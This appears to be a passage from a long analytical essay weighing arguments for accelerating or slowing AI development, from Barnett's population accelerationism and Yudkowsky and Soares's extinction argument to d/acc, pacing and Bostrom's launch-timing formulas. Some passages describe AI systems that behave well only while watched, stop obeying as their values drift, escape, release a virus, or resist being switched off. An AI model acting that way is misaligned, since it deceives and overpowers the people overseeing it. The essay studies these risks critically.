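Barnett presents a more careful argument as a consequence of total utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome has the greatest total wellbeing, whoever has it. Ten billion people with a wellbeing of 50 each have a total of 500 billion, while a trillion AI systems with a wellbeing of 1 each have a total of a trillion. On this theory the second world is better, although everyone in it is barely content. Because copying a program is much easier than raising a child, and human population growth is slowing, Barnett suggests that a total utilitarian could support faster AI as a kind of "population accelerationism". He adds that the AI systems might not even need to be conscious if satisfied preferences are what count.

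Critics answered that total utilitarians have little reason to care about when AI arrives. By one estimate, having AI a year sooner would add about one part in ten billion to the resources civilisation could eventually use. Making sure that AI systems can feel, and that they feel good, would be worth vastly more. Barnett replied that promoting large populations now might also make them more likely in the distant future, though he admits this is very speculative.

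In 2023 Barnett described a future he called very bad, in which AI takes over nearly all work within about ten years, people retire, and the machines stop obeying as their values drift. He has since explained that he objects to AI systems seizing power by force, which he considers possible but unlikely. If AI systems gained legal rights, did the work better and received power through law and trade, he thinks the result would probably be good, or at least neutral. People could live on dividends, welfare payments, gifts and the few jobs in which customers prefer a human.

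A peaceful handover could still turn out very badly. AI-run companies might legally buy up farmland and water rights until many people could not afford to eat. Barnett agrees that this would be terrible but expects AI to create so much wealth that supporting everyone would be easy. That may well be true, but someone would still have to choose to do it. Governments have needed ordinary people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and a government with machines for all three could ignore them. Barnett's distinction also depends on consent. People meaningfully consent to a transfer of power only if they can refuse it or later reverse it, and children born after the handover would have no say.

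### Hendrycks's attack and the defence of impartiality

Hendrycks considers utilitarians more dangerous than e/acc, because they sound compassionate and, he believes, have more influence inside AI companies. His essay uses the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary being that gets so much more pleasure from any resource than people do that utilitarians would have to give it everything. A blissful AI that anyone could copy would be a real utility monster. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom discuss a compromise in which such beings receive 99.99 percent of resources and humans keep 0.01 percent.

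Based on Bostrom's count of the stars in our supercluster, the human share would contain a billion stars, so its size is hardly the problem, though AI Frontiers compares it to a terrarium. Hendrycks makes the better point that nobody can guarantee the compromise. A consistent total utilitarian might well choose a gamble on cosmic bliss over certain human survival.

The essay's case against the people it accuses is weaker. It calls utilitarian influence a "severe insider threat" and urges the government to block it, yet it concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse human extinction. Some of its evidence is about who married or shared a house with whom, which proves little about what they would do.

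Defenders of impartiality reply that an unwelcome conclusion does not refute a principle. Impartiality also implied that slave owners should free their slaves, which the owners did not want to hear. Effective altruists worry about human extinction more than almost anyone, and a utilitarian can want humans to stay in control because AI might feel nothing, or might suffer. Hendrycks prefers a theory called Eigenism, which gives more weight to those more closely connected to oneself. One critic points out that the paper setting it out seems to give the family dog about three-quarters of the weight of all strangers from other cultures combined, which few people would call common sense.

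Impartiality alone gives no reason to replace anyone, a point both sides tend to overlook. It requires equal concern for equal interests, which protects the eight billion people now alive as well as any AI that can feel. The case for replacement also needs the premise that creating a new happy being is as good as sparing an existing one, which a person-affecting view denies. A couple who decide against a tenth child are not prejudiced against that child. Page's charge of speciesism is unfair to someone who merely declines to be replaced by a conscious machine, though it would be fair against someone who tormented one for fun.

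### What AI minds would have to be like

The successionist argument works only if AI systems have experiences, or at least preferences that matter morally without them. Some models behave as if they feel pain and pleasure, but this is weak evidence because they learned from human writing and would probably imitate such behaviour whether or not they felt anything. Their lives must also be good on balance, since a trillion suffering copies would be a catastrophe by utilitarian standards. Finally, each copy must count as a separate individual. If a thousand identical copies running in step have only a single experience between them, the argument's enormous populations contain far fewer individuals than copies.

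AI successors must also have good goals. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes whether an AI can suffer from whether its goals are good, and thinks the second matters more in the long run. Whether or not a machine is conscious, it might fill the galaxy with happy creatures or with misery, depending on its goals.

Even if AI minds met all these conditions, the case for succession would also need a reason why they couldn't flourish alongside people, and building them sooner would have to not lower the odds of a good result. A misaligned superintelligence might not aim at anyone's wellbeing, even its own. Successionists who want a flourishing civilisation therefore need the alignment problem to be solved first, as everyone else does.

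## The case for caution, including from those who share these aims

Many of the best-known arguments for slowing AI come from people who accept most of what accelerationists hope for. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He writes that he feels the urgency of medical progress, but he wants AI slowed so that work on preventing its risks can keep up. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants longer lives at least as much, but he wants everyone to stop trying to build superintelligence.

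### A transhumanist who wants to stop

Yudkowsky started out as an accelerationist. In 1996, as a teenager, he wrote an essay urging people to bring about superintelligence as soon as possible, and in 2000 he co-founded a non-profit to build it. He assumed that a mind much cleverer than ours would work out what was right and do it. Within a few years he decided he was wrong, because intelligence helps a mind achieve its goals without making those goals good. The non-profit, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), switched to studying how to give AI good goals, and today it campaigns against building superintelligence at all.

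Yudkowsky never gave up his transhumanism. After his younger brother died in 2004, aged 19, he wrote that people should abolish death instead of making peace with it. In a 2007 essay he described transhumanism as ordinary humanism without an age limit. Everyone agrees that it is good to pull a child off a railway track and to cure a sick 45-year-old, and he sees no reason why the same principle should not apply to a 95-year-old dying of old age.

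In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They do not object to superintelligence in principle. One of their suggestions is the transhumanist one of making people more intelligent first, so that they have a better chance of solving the safety problem.

### How training could lead to extinction

The argument of the book goes roughly as follows:

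1. AI can become far more capable than people.
2. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them in detail, so they can neither choose a system's goals precisely nor check what those goals are.
3. A very capable system will pursue goals, and they will differ from the ones its developers wanted.
4. A superintelligence with such goals would want resources that people need to live, and could take them.
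5. Nobody would get a second try.
6. So if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods, everyone dies.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) explains why AI is unlikely to stall at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the size of human brains. Within a year, programs that play the board game Go went from never beating a professional to never losing to one. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player after three days of practice, without seeing any human games.

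Go is an unusually favourable example, because AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games against itself on a perfect copy of the board. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss technologies such as self-driving cars, which have to learn from failures in real conditions. Developers must wait for that data, and people may not want the technology tested on them. This could delay superintelligence, but it gives no reason to think that progress will stop at human level.

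The claim about goals is harder to judge. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until a system gives the desired outputs, and researchers understand only a small part of what those numbers do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which in effect trained our ancestors to leave offspring. A taste for sweet things helped because sugar supplied energy. Once people were clever enough, they invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. An AI might similarly acquire preferences that lead it to do what its developers want during training, but not when it has more options.

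Critics have two good replies to this comparison. In 2023 the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope pointed out that evolution could select only genes, which shape what people want very indirectly, whereas training changes the system that makes the decisions. Developers can also test the result and train it again. Dog breeders, who unlike evolution select traits deliberately, have produced animals that are reliably friendly to people. The philosopher William MacAskill adds that imperfect goals need not be catastrophic. Most people still want children, even though evolution did not make them want as many as possible.

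Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that dog breeders have always been cleverer than their dogs. Training rewards behaviour that looks good to the trainers, and a system that understands this may behave well only while they are watching. Today's models generally behave helpfully, which is some evidence against their book, but these models could not overpower their makers if they tried.

Nearly any goal gives an AI a reason to gather resources and prevent people from switching it off. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells a story in which an AI escapes, makes money and eventually releases a virus. The story isn't meant as a forecast. People could expect to lose to such an AI without knowing how, as a beginner can when playing a chess grandmaster. One reply is that an AI with even a little concern for people could leave us the Earth and take the rest of the solar system. Yudkowsky answered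 in 2024 that the Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, is $77, and Arnault won't send $77 to everyone who asks. The comparison shows that a request being small doesn't make it likely to be granted, but it doesn't show that an AI trained on human writing would feel no concern at all for people.

The claim that nobody would get a second try depends on how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. If systems improve gradually, developers can learn from the failures of weak ones. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that these lessons will carry over to the first system that could win against humanity. OpenAI has bet on gradual improvement, but *Pacing consensus* (Sloan 2026) quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as believing that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum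 speed for much longer".

Being worried about the disaster the book predicts is much easier to defend than being certain of it. If a reader gives each of the book's first five claims an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is about 33 percent. Yudkowsky dislikes this kind of calculation because people who split a prediction into many steps tend to be too doubtful about each one, and because a disaster might not need every step. Even 33 percent would be an appalling risk. People's estimates are also rather unstable. According to MIRI, Hinton once suggested 10 percent over twenty years as a reasonable figure for governments, and said in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was above 50 percent.

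### The same wish, opposite policies

Suppose a 45-year-old cares only about living long enough to benefit from a cure for ageing, and expects a safe superintelligence to provide one. She has about a 70 percent chance of living another thirty years. If people used those years to reduce the risk of misalignment to 5 percent, waiting would give her a 66 percent chance of getting the cure. She should therefore want to wait if she thinks today's risk is above about one in three, and otherwise want superintelligence now.

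Andreessen and Yudkowsky could both put honest estimates into this calculation and reach opposite policies, even if they value life equally. Accelerationists are therefore wrong to accuse people like Yudkowsky of being at ease with death, and advocates of caution are equally wrong to treat transhumanism as the source of the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop advanced AI development because they put today's risk close to 100 percent.

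### Choosing the order of inventions

Someone with a less extreme estimate may not want to stop any technology, but may still care which ones arrive first. Bostrom named this idea differential technological development in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He doubted that people could permanently prevent a technology with large commercial potential, but thought they could influence the order in which technologies arrive. He argued that they should slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. His main example was molecular nanotechnology, where he wanted defences in place before many countries had weapons based on it. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* turned the idea into a general principle.

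The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than how soon they arrive. Suppose engineered viruses become easy to make in 2035 and a good defence arrives in 2040, with a 2 percent chance of disaster in each unprotected year. The total risk over the five-year gap is nearly 10 percent. Bringing both technologies forward by three years leaves the gap and the risk unchanged. Bringing only the defence forward, to 2036, cuts the risk to 2 percent.

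In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and four colleagues developed the principle for governments and research funders. One of the four was Anders Sandberg, who wrote the defence of morphological freedom. They distinguish three kinds of technology that reduce risk:

- safety technologies make the dangerous technology itself less harmful, as a containment building does for a nuclear reactor;
- defensive technologies protect people from its effects, as vaccines do;
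- substitutes provide similar benefits with less danger, as solar panels do for coal.

Solar power is their most convincing precedent. Governments subsidised it long before it could compete, and the price of panels fell by about 90 percent in the 2010s. Applied to AI, the principle would favour tools for understanding what happens inside a model, more secure software, and narrow systems such as AlphaFold instead of a general superintelligence.

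Sandbrink and colleagues recognise that funders must be able to predict a technology's effects and influence when it arrives, and they think both are sometimes possible. It was easy to see that solar panels would emit no smoke, but the side effects of AI research are much harder to predict. Critics of planning can fairly object that Hayek distrusted this kind of forecast, but governments already have to make some forecast when they choose which research to fund.

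People who favor growth can accept this principle without giving up much. Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, argues that safety is part of progress. Flying became far safer in the twentieth century because engineers studied crashes and invented better equipment, and more people flew as a result.

### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and has given millions of dollars to ageing research, replied to Andreessen's manifesto in November 2023. He agreed that technology has been overwhelmingly good and that delaying it usually does great harm. But he thought AI was different because it could become a new kind of mind that outcompetes ours. He proposed "d/acc", in which the d can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential.

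Buterin observes that some technologies make attack easier and others make defence easier. He thinks people are freer where defence is easy, and points to Switzerland, whose mountains helped protect its self-governing communities. Where attack is easy, people turn to a powerful ruler for protection. Someone who distrusts the state therefore has a particular reason to fund defensive technology, which makes policing less necessary.

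His examples cover biology, computer security, information and the physical world. Better air filters and a type of ultraviolet light that may be safe for people could stop airborne diseases from spreading indoors, whoever made the virus. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that she is over 18 without revealing her name or birthday. Community Notes, on the social network X, adds a correction to a post only when users who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful, so no central office has to decide what is true. Home solar power and satellite internet keep working when an attack disables the main network.

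The obvious objection is that defence and offence can be hard to tell apart. A program that finds flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders, and research on how a virus might mutate can guide vaccine makers or terrorists. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on human judgments, partly to make it safer. The method later helped turn language models into chatbots, whose popularity intensified the AI race.

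A tool's effect can also depend on how much people use it. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, one of Sandbrink's co-authors, argued in 2019 that a little automated searching for software flaws may favour attackers, who need only one flaw that the defenders missed. With enough searching, the defenders may find and fix nearly all of the flaws. So a funder can't always tell from the tool alone whether it will favour attackers or defenders.

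Buterin's best examples avoid this problem, since nobody can use an air filter as a weapon. Unfortunately, they would also help least against a misaligned superintelligence, which could choose a method that the filters don't stop. In January 2025 Buterin acknowledged that powerful AI might arrive before the defences were ready. He suggested making those who use, deploy or develop AI legally liable for harm, and preparing a stronger measure in case this was not enough. Under that measure, chips for large AI systems would need digital signatures every week from three international bodies. If these bodies withheld the signatures, they could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

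The proposal is remarkable coming from Buterin, a champion of decentralisation. He designed it so that the signatures would work for every chip or for none, which would stop the signers from favouring a friend or punishing an enemy. They would still hold enormous power, though a switch that can only slow everyone is less tempting to abuse than a superintelligence. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, also proposed a delay in July 2026. Its plan would put off superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more openness from AI companies, and dividing power among more companies and countries. One of its writers, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, argues that delay gives society more time to prepare.

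### Slower in order to be faster

A committed accelerationist may find all this too defensive but can still favour a slower pace on purely accelerationist grounds. Rao's *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, published days after Coxon's resignation, adapts its motto from a soldiers' saying, "slow is smooth and smooth is fast". A soldier who rushes to reload fumbles, has to start again, and finishes later than one who reloads steadily.

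Gene therapy shows how an accident can set a technology back. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a fairly mild form of a liver disease, died four days after researchers in Philadelphia gave him an engineered virus. Investigators found that the team had failed to report earlier side effects properly. Regulators halted trials there, investors left the field, and the United States did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017. The science was difficult and would have taken years anyway, but many researchers think the death delayed it. If an AI accident killed thousands of people, the public might demand a far harsher halt than any now proposed.

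This argument would not persuade Yudkowsky, since it assumes that people survive the accident and learn from it. It is meant for people who think AI is mostly safe and want the benefits soon. It also depends on a political forecast, because a harsh reaction is likely after only some accidents. For example, deaths from cars never led to a ban on cars.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes pacing as choosing the speed of AI development, going faster when security and institutions can cope and slower when they can't. He thinks a pause, by contrast, risks halting progress only for it to resume later in a worse position. But he admits that nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in practice, so opponents can accuse its supporters of wanting things they don't, and supporters can promise benefits it wouldn't bring. *Should we pace AI self improvement*, an essay on the blog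 Noahpinion, identifies three claims in an open letter that asks for the ability to pace: AI companies are close to fully automating their own research, doing so would be seriously dangerous, and the option to slow down is a good remedy. An accelerationist could accept the first two claims and still doubt the third.

Rao supports pacing but criticises the people who usually ask for it. *EA Safety* (Rao, 2026), published four days after the pacing essay, considers the stated aims of the network of effective altruists, longtermists and AI safety researchers mostly good. It objects that they express uncertainty as numbers inside a model while hardly doubting the model, including its assumptions about what has value and who gets to set priorities. Moving an estimate from 80 to 60 percent looks humble, but it doesn't help if the categories are wrong. This is a fair warning about much of the arithmetic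 in this debate, and it applies equally to accelerationists who multiply daily deaths by years of delay. But a person who refuses to use numbers still has to decide whether a risk is worth taking.

### Critics who want a different future

Other critics reject transhumanists' goals as well as the speed at which they want to pursue them. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas made an early argument of this kind in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He argued that older moral theories dealt mainly with what people do to others nearby, because nobody could damage nature or the human species as a whole. The effects of modern technology accumulate, reach far into the future and may be impossible to undo, and our power to cause them has outgrown our ability to predict them. Jonas concluded that people have a new duty to act in ways compatible with "the permanence of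 genuine human life".

Jonas concluded from this duty that when forecasts are uncertain and humanity's survival is at stake, people should give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one. He argued that the right to gamble with one's own life does not extend to gambling with everyone's, and that humanity needs to survive more than it needs to improve. Bostrom compares probabilities, and by his reasoning a large enough gain in safety elsewhere would justify a small enough risk of extinction. Jonas rules out gambling with humanity for the sake of improvement, however good the odds. A cure for ageing would not tempt him either, because he thought death makes room for new people who see the world afresh.

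Jonas's rule works well when only one choice is dangerous. If Aschenbrenner is right that stagnation also threatens survival, both choices have a bad forecast and the rule gives no way to choose between them. The precautionary principle, which owes something to Jonas, has a similar problem. Jonas also wondered whether a well-meaning tyranny might impose the necessary sacrifices better than a democracy could, which a libertarian will see as proof that fear of technology leads to despotism. But the duty to protect humanity doesn't require a tyrant, and a tyrant with advanced AI would be one of the dangers to humanity.

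Pope Leo XIV reaches a similar practical conclusion from religious premises. He chose his name in 2025 partly in honour of Leo XIII, who defended workers during the industrial revolution, and said that AI raises comparable questions about human dignity, justice and labour. In 2026 he called for politics able to slow things down. In Catholic teaching, human dignity comes from God and does not depend on ability, so a cleverer machine would have no claim to replace us. His call also contradicts Land, who thinks no one can or should steer technology. He asks for less than Yudkowsky does, because a government can have the power to slow AI without using it. Many secular people who want to pace AI want governments to have much the same power.

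Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the social harms of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres criticise both accelerationists and their usual opponents. In a 2024 paper they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements share members, funders and the goal of perfecting humanity, which they trace to twentieth-century eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was later president of the British Eugenics Society. In their view, hopes of utopia and fears of extinction both make general AI seem supremely important and help companies raise money to build it. Meanwhile, people suffer ordinary harms from AI, such as underpaid work labelling data and discrimination by biased systems.

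Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on their historical one. Engineers test a bridge or a drug against a defined purpose, but a system meant to do everything has none, so they argue that nobody can say what would count as testing it properly. They therefore want researchers to build systems for specific tasks and stop trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites them among researchers who dispute the motives, values and scientific standing of claims about AGI.

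An idea's origins don't show that it is false or harmful. Eugenicists sterilised people by force, while Sandberg's morphological freedom protects the right to refuse any treatment. The acronym also groups together people who disagree about nearly everything that matters here, including whether to build superintelligence. Gebru and Torres have a stronger argument about the effects of the safety movement, because warning that a technology could be all-powerful may attract people who want that power. DeepMind's founders met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI.

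Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, attributes the sudden prominence of extinction risk partly to an apparently coordinated effort by "TESCREAL folks" to publicise Coxon's resignation. Such an effort, if it happened, would explain why people heard the warning but would not show that the warning was wrong. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, is similarly suspicious of the movement but fears extinction by AI more. He considers effective altruists too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to machines, and wants humanists to lead the opposition instead.

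### Outside both camps

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) argue that accelerationists and advocates of a slowdown make the same mistake. They sort opinions by whether a person takes seriously AI's transformative power and whether that person takes seriously the obstacles between a new ability and its effects on society. Many heads of AI companies take the power seriously but not the obstacles, as when they predict a century of progress within a few years. So do many of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology because they too think its abilities alone will determine what happens.

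People who defend existing institutions, by contrast, tend to notice the obstacles but treat current rules and professions as fixed, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both questions seriously. In medicine, where people often point out that clinical trials are slow and go no further, they would also ask whether computers could do some of the testing and how regulators would have to change.

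Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They used "normal" to mean that people should not think of AI as a separate species, not that AI is minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. By November 2026 the three writers expected AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and took seriously the possibility that AI would automate AI research. They put more weight on a growing gap between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This result describes the agents of 2026 and does not establish a permanent limit. The writers plan to repeat the test with better models.

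They accept that slowing change can gain valuable time, but they don't want it to become a goal in itself. Because they expect highly capable models to stay widely available, they consider alignment only one defence among many and want far more work on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Their position resembles d/acc, with more emphasis on reforming institutions and less on inventing new tools.

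Their account fits AI's benefits better than its dangers. A hospital that wants to use AI has to buy it, train its staff and satisfy a regulator, which takes time. A criminal who uses AI to break into the hospital's computers skips those steps, and so would an AI acting against its makers. Resilience works against the criminal, because the hospital can restore its records from backups and fix the flaw. It would work against the AI only if the AI were weak enough for people to recover from what it did, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that a superintelligence would be that weak.

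## Whether delay costs living people more than it protects them

Andreessen counts the deaths that delay would cause but never estimates the risk of going ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares are so sure of that risk that the deaths from waiting hardly affect their conclusion. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) includes both kinds of death in one calculation to find the launch date that would give people now alive the highest life expectancy.

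Bostrom had already discussed whether to speed up or slow down superintelligence in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), and *Astronomical Waste* had noted that speed matters much more on a person-affecting view. The 2026 paper adopts that view and leaves the impersonal one for later work. It also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds.

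### The surgery analogy

Some critics compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that someone who refuses to play roulette goes home safe, whereas people who refuse to build superintelligence will still die of old age or disease. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

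He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live some months, with a daily risk of death that slowly rises. Surgery might kill the patient immediately, but if it works, it brings many healthy years. Whether to operate, and when, depends on how much risk the patient will tolerate and whether a better surgeon is likely to become available.

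His first model compares only two choices, launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a safe superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

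(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on how much life the technology adds. If it raised the average from 40 years to only 60, the break-even risk would be one in three.

The 97 percent figure is little help in deciding what to do now, because hardly anyone has to choose between building advanced AI now and never building it. The decision is also less urgent than the heart patient's. The patient has months to live, while the average person has 40 years, which leaves a long time to find a safer way to build advanced AI.

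### How long to wait

The second model lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. The wait that maximises expected life is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where

- t* is the best number of years to wait;
- p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone;
- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 2.5 percent;
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400;
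- r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g), so a 10 percent yearly fall gives an r of about 0.105;
- ln is the natural logarithm.

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. Otherwise people should wait until the risk has fallen to a threshold of (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). The initial risk affects how long that takes but doesn't change the threshold.

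| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The top row favors hurrying when research is going badly, odd as that looks, because each year of waiting then removes little risk. Suppose the risk is 50 percent and falls by 1 percent of itself each year. Waiting a year lowers it by half a percentage point. During that year 2.5 percent of people die, each of whom would have had an even chance of a very long life, so the wait lowers the average person's chance of one by about 1.25 percentage points. Waiting loses more than it gains, and the comparison will be much the same next year. If the risk instead falls by 10 percent of itself each year,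 the first year of waiting lowers it by about five points and is clearly worth it.

Very fast progress also shortens the wait, because the work is soon done. With an initial risk of 50 percent, the longest wait the formula gives is about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by roughly 8 percent a year.

In Bostrom's model, if nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe and nobody is learning, the best course is to launch it at once, unless the risk is above about 97 percent, in which case the best course is never to launch. Someone who thinks nobody is learning would normally see that as a reason to stop, but the model includes no other way of saving the people who are dying. The rate of safety progress therefore matters as much as the initial risk, and nobody has measured that rate.

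Estimates of the initial risk vary widely. The survey of AI researchers mentioned earlier had a median of 5 to 10 percent. At 10 percent, the formula favours waiting only if safety work removes more than about a fifth of the remaining risk each year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a 50 percent chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano also sees a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year, and thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling it.

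If Christiano is right about the risk and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of nine years. That is far slower than the path Christiano describes, so the model can support a slowdown. But a disaster might not kill everyone, and Bostrom cites Christiano among those who doubt that a misaligned superintelligence would. If only half of the disasters killed everyone, the initial risk in the formula would be 25 percent and the wait would be less than three years. The formula would then count survivors of the other disasters as getting longer lives, though they might never get them.

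The model also exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. It gives everyone the same 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, which produces the right average lifespan but puts too many of the deaths early. Only about 0.8 percent of people die in a typical year, since most people now alive will die decades from now, in old age. The best launch date depends on the death rate at the time. Using 0.8 percent instead of 2.5 lowers the threshold for 10 percent yearly progress from 19 percent to about 6. With an initial risk of 50 percent, the wait grows from nine years to more than nineteen. People now alive would get older during such a wait and die at a higher rate, so the right wait is probably between those two figures, but still much longer than nine years.

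By contrast, the 1,400-year figure matters less than one might expect. Some readers called it arbitrary and thought that a million years would make launching at once the best choice in the model in nearly every case, but even a successful launch that abolished death entirely would raise the threshold only from 18.6 to 19.2 percent. Once the gain is huge, people mostly want the best chance of reaching it, and a larger gain doesn't change how they should do that. But if superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the nine-year wait would again become more than nineteen.

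### Impatience, better lives and fear of losing

Bostrom then adds three complications. People may care less about years in the distant future, life after superintelligence may be better as well as longer, and people may be unwilling to gamble with their lives. The next table applies his formulas to an initial risk of 50 percent, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Wait if risk falls 1% a year | Wait if risk falls 10% a year | Wait if risk falls 50% a year |
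|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 29 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life afterwards is twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Moderate aversion to risk | about 4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

At a discount rate of 3 percent, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as this year. An average person's 1,400 years shrink to the equivalent of 33, while the 40 they already expect shrink to 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice the one they already expect, so they should accept less risk to get it. Discounting at this rate would lower the break-even risk in the first model from 97 to 44 percent.

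If life after a safe launch is much better, discounting can instead favor an earlier launch, because impatient people want the good years to start soon. Bostrom finds that this effect levels off, so making the later life 1,000 times better changes little compared with a more modest improvement. The reason is the same as for why abolishing death changed little.

Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. Bostrom represents this reluctance with figures from health economics, under which doubling a lifespan makes it only about 1.7 times as valuable. This adds a fairly small amount of caution. In the middle column, people would launch at a risk of about 21 percent instead of 25.

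Bostrom concludes that these adjustments move the answer in predictable directions "without overturning the basic result". That holds in the last two columns, where the waits change by a few years at most, but not in the first, where safety progress is slow. There, a discount rate that economists consider ordinary changes the answer from an immediate launch to a 29-year wait, and a guess about the quality of life after launch changes it back. If safety research is slow, the model can therefore give almost any launch date, depending on the assumptions chosen.

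### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the model so far, safety progress is steady and people could launch superintelligence today. Bostrom's later versions drop both assumptions. They divide the time before launch into a first phase, before anyone has built AGI, and a second, when a system exists but its developers hold it back. He thinks safety work would be unusually productive at the start of the second phase, because researchers could study the real system, run it under controlled conditions, look for ways it fails and use its abilities to help them. He calls this a safety windfall.

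He expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year. With the easier problems solved, progress would then drop back to roughly its earlier rate for several years before becoming very slow.

Under the threshold rule, this favours a short pause. Suppose a new system carries a 20 percent risk, and safety work halves that risk in the first year but removes only 5 percent of what is left in each later year. During the first year the launch threshold is 3.4 percent, so people should wait. After that year the risk is 10 percent and progress slows, which raises the threshold to 32 percent, so they should launch. Without the rapid first year of safety progress, they should have launched at the start.

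The same reasoning can favour hurrying through the first phase. If people make little safety progress until they have a real system to study, many people die during each year of waiting for one, while safety improves little. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI would normally arrive in five years, but the best plan for one level of risk is to speed up and launch after 1.3 years. His motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and then slow down before they deploy it widely.

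This strategy has two weak points. It assumes that hurrying does not itself make the system more dangerous, though developers who rush may well choose a design that is harder to understand. It also requires someone to be able to pause at the end. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a company to pause by giving up part of its lead over competitors, but he notes that any such lead is now a few months at most. If the leading companies arrive together and none can wait without falling behind, they will have rushed and no pause will follow. Bostrom also lists many ways an attempt to impose a pause could backfire.

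In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, but developers can test it. Its initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven levels from 1 to 99 percent. The developers run a test each time safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk, and the system's chance of failing equals its current risk. By the first test, the average risk is 40 percent. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24 percent, and a failure raises it to about 64 percent. Repeated tests are good at identifying very dangerous systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

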